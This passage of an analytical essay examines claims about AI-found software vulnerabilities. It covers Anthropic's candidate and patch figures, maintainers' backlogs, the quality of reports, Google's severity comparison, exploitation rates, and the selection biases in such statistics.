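The credit for Firefox's fixes is fairly clear because Mozilla has described its work with Anthropic. For Chrome, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, found a 563 per cent increase in published CVEs. It suspects that AI tools were responsible but has no concrete confirmation, so those vulnerabilities can't all be reliably counted as AI discoveries.

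### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's search of open-source software is far larger than AISLE's, and its published figures let readers follow findings from one stage to the next. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. By May 2026 the search had produced 23,019 candidates from more than 1,000 projects, according to Help Net Security's news report *Anthropic*. Of these, 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and judged more than 90 per cent of those 1,752 to be real.

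That is a high rate, but it may not hold for the remaining 4,450 serious candidates, especially if the reviewers began with the most convincing ones. It also doesn't cover the roughly 16,800 less serious candidates. The total of 23,019 is therefore a count of possible vulnerabilities.

After the review, Anthropic reports vulnerabilities privately to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. On 22 May, it knew of 97 patches, and 88 of the patched vulnerabilities had a CVE number or a GitHub security advisory. The totals for November come from Anthropic (2026):

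| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

Vulnerability reports can be correct even if few of them have led to patches. A volunteer who fixes one vulnerability a week will fix about 13 in 90 days. If every report is real, that is 65 per cent of the total when the project receives 20 reports, but only 13 per cent when it receives 100.

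The patch count also lags behind the disclosures because many reports are recent, but that can't explain all of the gap. By November, maintainers had known about the 1,596 vulnerabilities from May for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches were for those vulnerabilities, 967 would still have no known patch. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 vulnerabilities, even if Anthropic disclosed no more.

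Maintainers appear to be short of time. Anthropic said in May that some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high and critical vulnerabilities it had disclosed (14 per cent), which leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports (2 per cent). This difference would make sense if maintainers with too little time fixed the worst problems first, but it could also arise if more of the minor reports were wrong or if Anthropic sent the serious ones earlier.

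The workload extends beyond Anthropic's reports. CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) describes a sharp increase in vulnerability-related work among participants, about half of whom handle incoming reports. Larger organisations can respond on a larger scale. For example, Microsoft's July 2026 update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

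Some of the missing patches may exist without Anthropic's knowledge. The company warned that maintainers and other researchers would fix some bugs on their own before it reported them, and those fixes may never appear in its count. VulnCheck also found an inconsistency in Anthropic's own records. At one point the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the public ledger of disclosures listed 202 as fixed.

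The best way to tell whether a low patch count comes from false reports or slow repairs would be to publish the outcome of every disclosed report: fixed, rejected, duplicate, or still waiting. Many rejections among the reports maintainers had examined would cast doubt on the reports' quality, but if maintainers had rejected few and left most unread, the low patch count would mainly reflect how many reports they could handle.

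### Good reports and bad ones

Maintainers' opinions of AI-generated reports vary, partly because the reports vary in quality. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, praised the quality of AISLE's reports, which included steps to reproduce each problem, an analysis of its cause and a proposed patch. His comments appear in AISLE's own announcement, which was unlikely to include criticism, but OpenSSL also confirmed the vulnerabilities and fixed them.

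Many other projects fare worse. Anthropic's May update mentioned a flood of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports on top of the usual difficulties of maintaining open-source software. A stranger can ask a model for vulnerabilities and forward its answer without running anything, which leaves the maintainer to do the checking that AISLE's researchers did before they contacted OpenSSL.

Results from one carefully run campaign therefore don't show how reliable AI-generated reports are in general. Reports from the same model can be useful or useless depending on whether somebody tested the findings. To judge the system itself, outsiders would need to see its reports from before human review as well as those that passed.

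### Are AI-found vulnerabilities more serious?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares vulnerabilities that AI probably discovered with all others. The figures below come from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), except the last row, which is the remainder after subtracting the low and medium shares. Remote code execution (RCE) means an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

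| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Neither low nor medium | 3% | 3% |

The AI-found vulnerabilities were more often rated medium risk and less often low risk. Judging by the rounded figures, the share rated above medium was about the same in both groups. These are Google's own ratings, which differ from the CVSS scores in public databases.

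Google attributes much of the difference to the choice of targets, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Researchers tend to point AI agents at infrastructure and at code that separates users with different privileges, where mistakes are more likely to be serious.

The mix of software could by itself produce Google's two percentages, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 per cent of vulnerabilities in server software allow remote code execution, compared with 10 per cent of those in web plugins, no matter who finds them. If 80 per cent of the AI-found vulnerabilities are in servers and the rest are in plugins, 50 per cent of them will allow remote code execution. If only 32 per cent of the others are in servers, the rate for that group will be 26 per cent. A comparison within the same products would show whether any difference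 remains.

The labels are another source of error. CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery, so Google had to infer which vulnerabilities belonged in the AI group. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) reports that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Some AI discoveries are missing from the data, and others are probably in the wrong group. If the mislabelling is random, it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. But companies have more reason to advertise AI's role in finding a serious flaw than a trivial one, which would make AI-found vulnerabilities look more serious than they are.

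### Do attackers use them?

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined how often attackers exploited AI-found vulnerabilities after disclosure. Garrity combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, for a total of 1,061 vulnerabilities. People may have done much of the work in some cases, because "AI-found" here includes "AI-assisted" discovery. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, had evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 per cent. The rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4 per cent, so he concluded that AI-found ones were no more likely to be exploited.

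The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 1.4 per cent is the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of CVEs published in that period, which must have been about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), so at most 347 were published in the first half of 2026. About 200 reached the list within 31 days of publication. The rate for vulnerabilities published in the half-year was therefore between about 0.6 and 1 per cent.

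If most of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities were equally recent, they may have been somewhat more likely to be exploited than others of the same age. Fourteen exploited cases are too few to be sure, since the 95 per cent interval for their exploitation rate runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent.

It is also early to measure exploitation. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's campaign started in April and comparable ones from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. VulnCheck found a median delay of 80 days between a vulnerability's publication and evidence of its exploitation, so attackers had little time to use many of these vulnerabilities before the study ended.

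Exploitation rates also depend on which company tracks the attacks. Help Net Security reports that Google observed attacks on 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, while VulnCheck counted 495 in six months. A third of VulnCheck's cases involved content management systems, many of them WordPress plugins. Rates from the two companies can't be compared with each other.

Attackers quickly exploited at least one vulnerability found by AI. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and one group of attackers used it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google called confirmed attacks of this kind an early indicator rather than an established trend.

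How severe a vulnerability is, or whether it has been exploited, doesn't show whether another method would have found it. A fuzzer may easily find a dangerous flaw, and an expert may need weeks to find a harmless one.

### Other reasons for a long list

A careful search of neglected code can find many vulnerabilities, whatever the method. Five of AISLE's twelve OpenSSL bugs were in code for PKCS#12 and PKCS#7, two long-established formats for storing keys and signed data. Perhaps few people had read that code closely in recent years. But the twelve bugs span more than eight parts of the library, so neglect of one part can't explain them all. Audits and coverage reports would rule out neglect if they showed that the faulty functions had recently been checked thoroughly.

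The choice of targets can affect the number of vulnerabilities found as well as their severity. A company that first tries a few files from many projects, then concentrates on the most promising projects, will find more vulnerabilities per project than one that picks projects at random. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but the number found per project doesn't apply to ordinary software. If the company published its list of targets before the search began, readers could tell whether it had selected them by their early results.

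Searches that find nothing are less likely to become known. AISLE announced in September 2026 that it had found six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none there. As a competitor, AISLE has an obvious reason to publicise the other companies' failure and less reason to publicise its own. If a company tries 50 projects and writes about only the five in which it succeeded, readers see a perfect record. A public log of every search, with its budget and result, would correct this. Anthropic's count of scanned projects helps, but a project without disclosures may have candidate vulnerabilities that nobody has reviewed yet.

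Even a complete log would cover only one side of the comparison. AISLE searched OpenSSL for months, and a team of experts working full-time for the same period, or a fuzzer with newly written harnesses, might also have found a dozen vulnerabilities. AISLE says it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities assigned CVE numbers in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how hard anyone else was looking. Finding out whether experts or a fuzzer could have matched AISLE would take a rediscovery test on the August 2025 version of OpenSSL, with budgets equal to AISLE's. Google's parallel use of Fuzzilli and BigSleep on V8 is closer to an equal comparison, and there the two tools found similar numbers of vulnerabilities.

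Finally, part of the credit may belong to the people who chose the files and discarded the bad leads. Complete session logs, with the hours people spent and the candidates they rejected, would show how much of the search the system did by itself. A repeat run without those people would be a better test. Fort reports that AISLE and Anthropic independently discovered the AES flaw in OpenSSL's April release, so one team's particular insight is unlikely to explain that find. This is only limited evidence of what the system did by itself, because both teams included skilled researchers.
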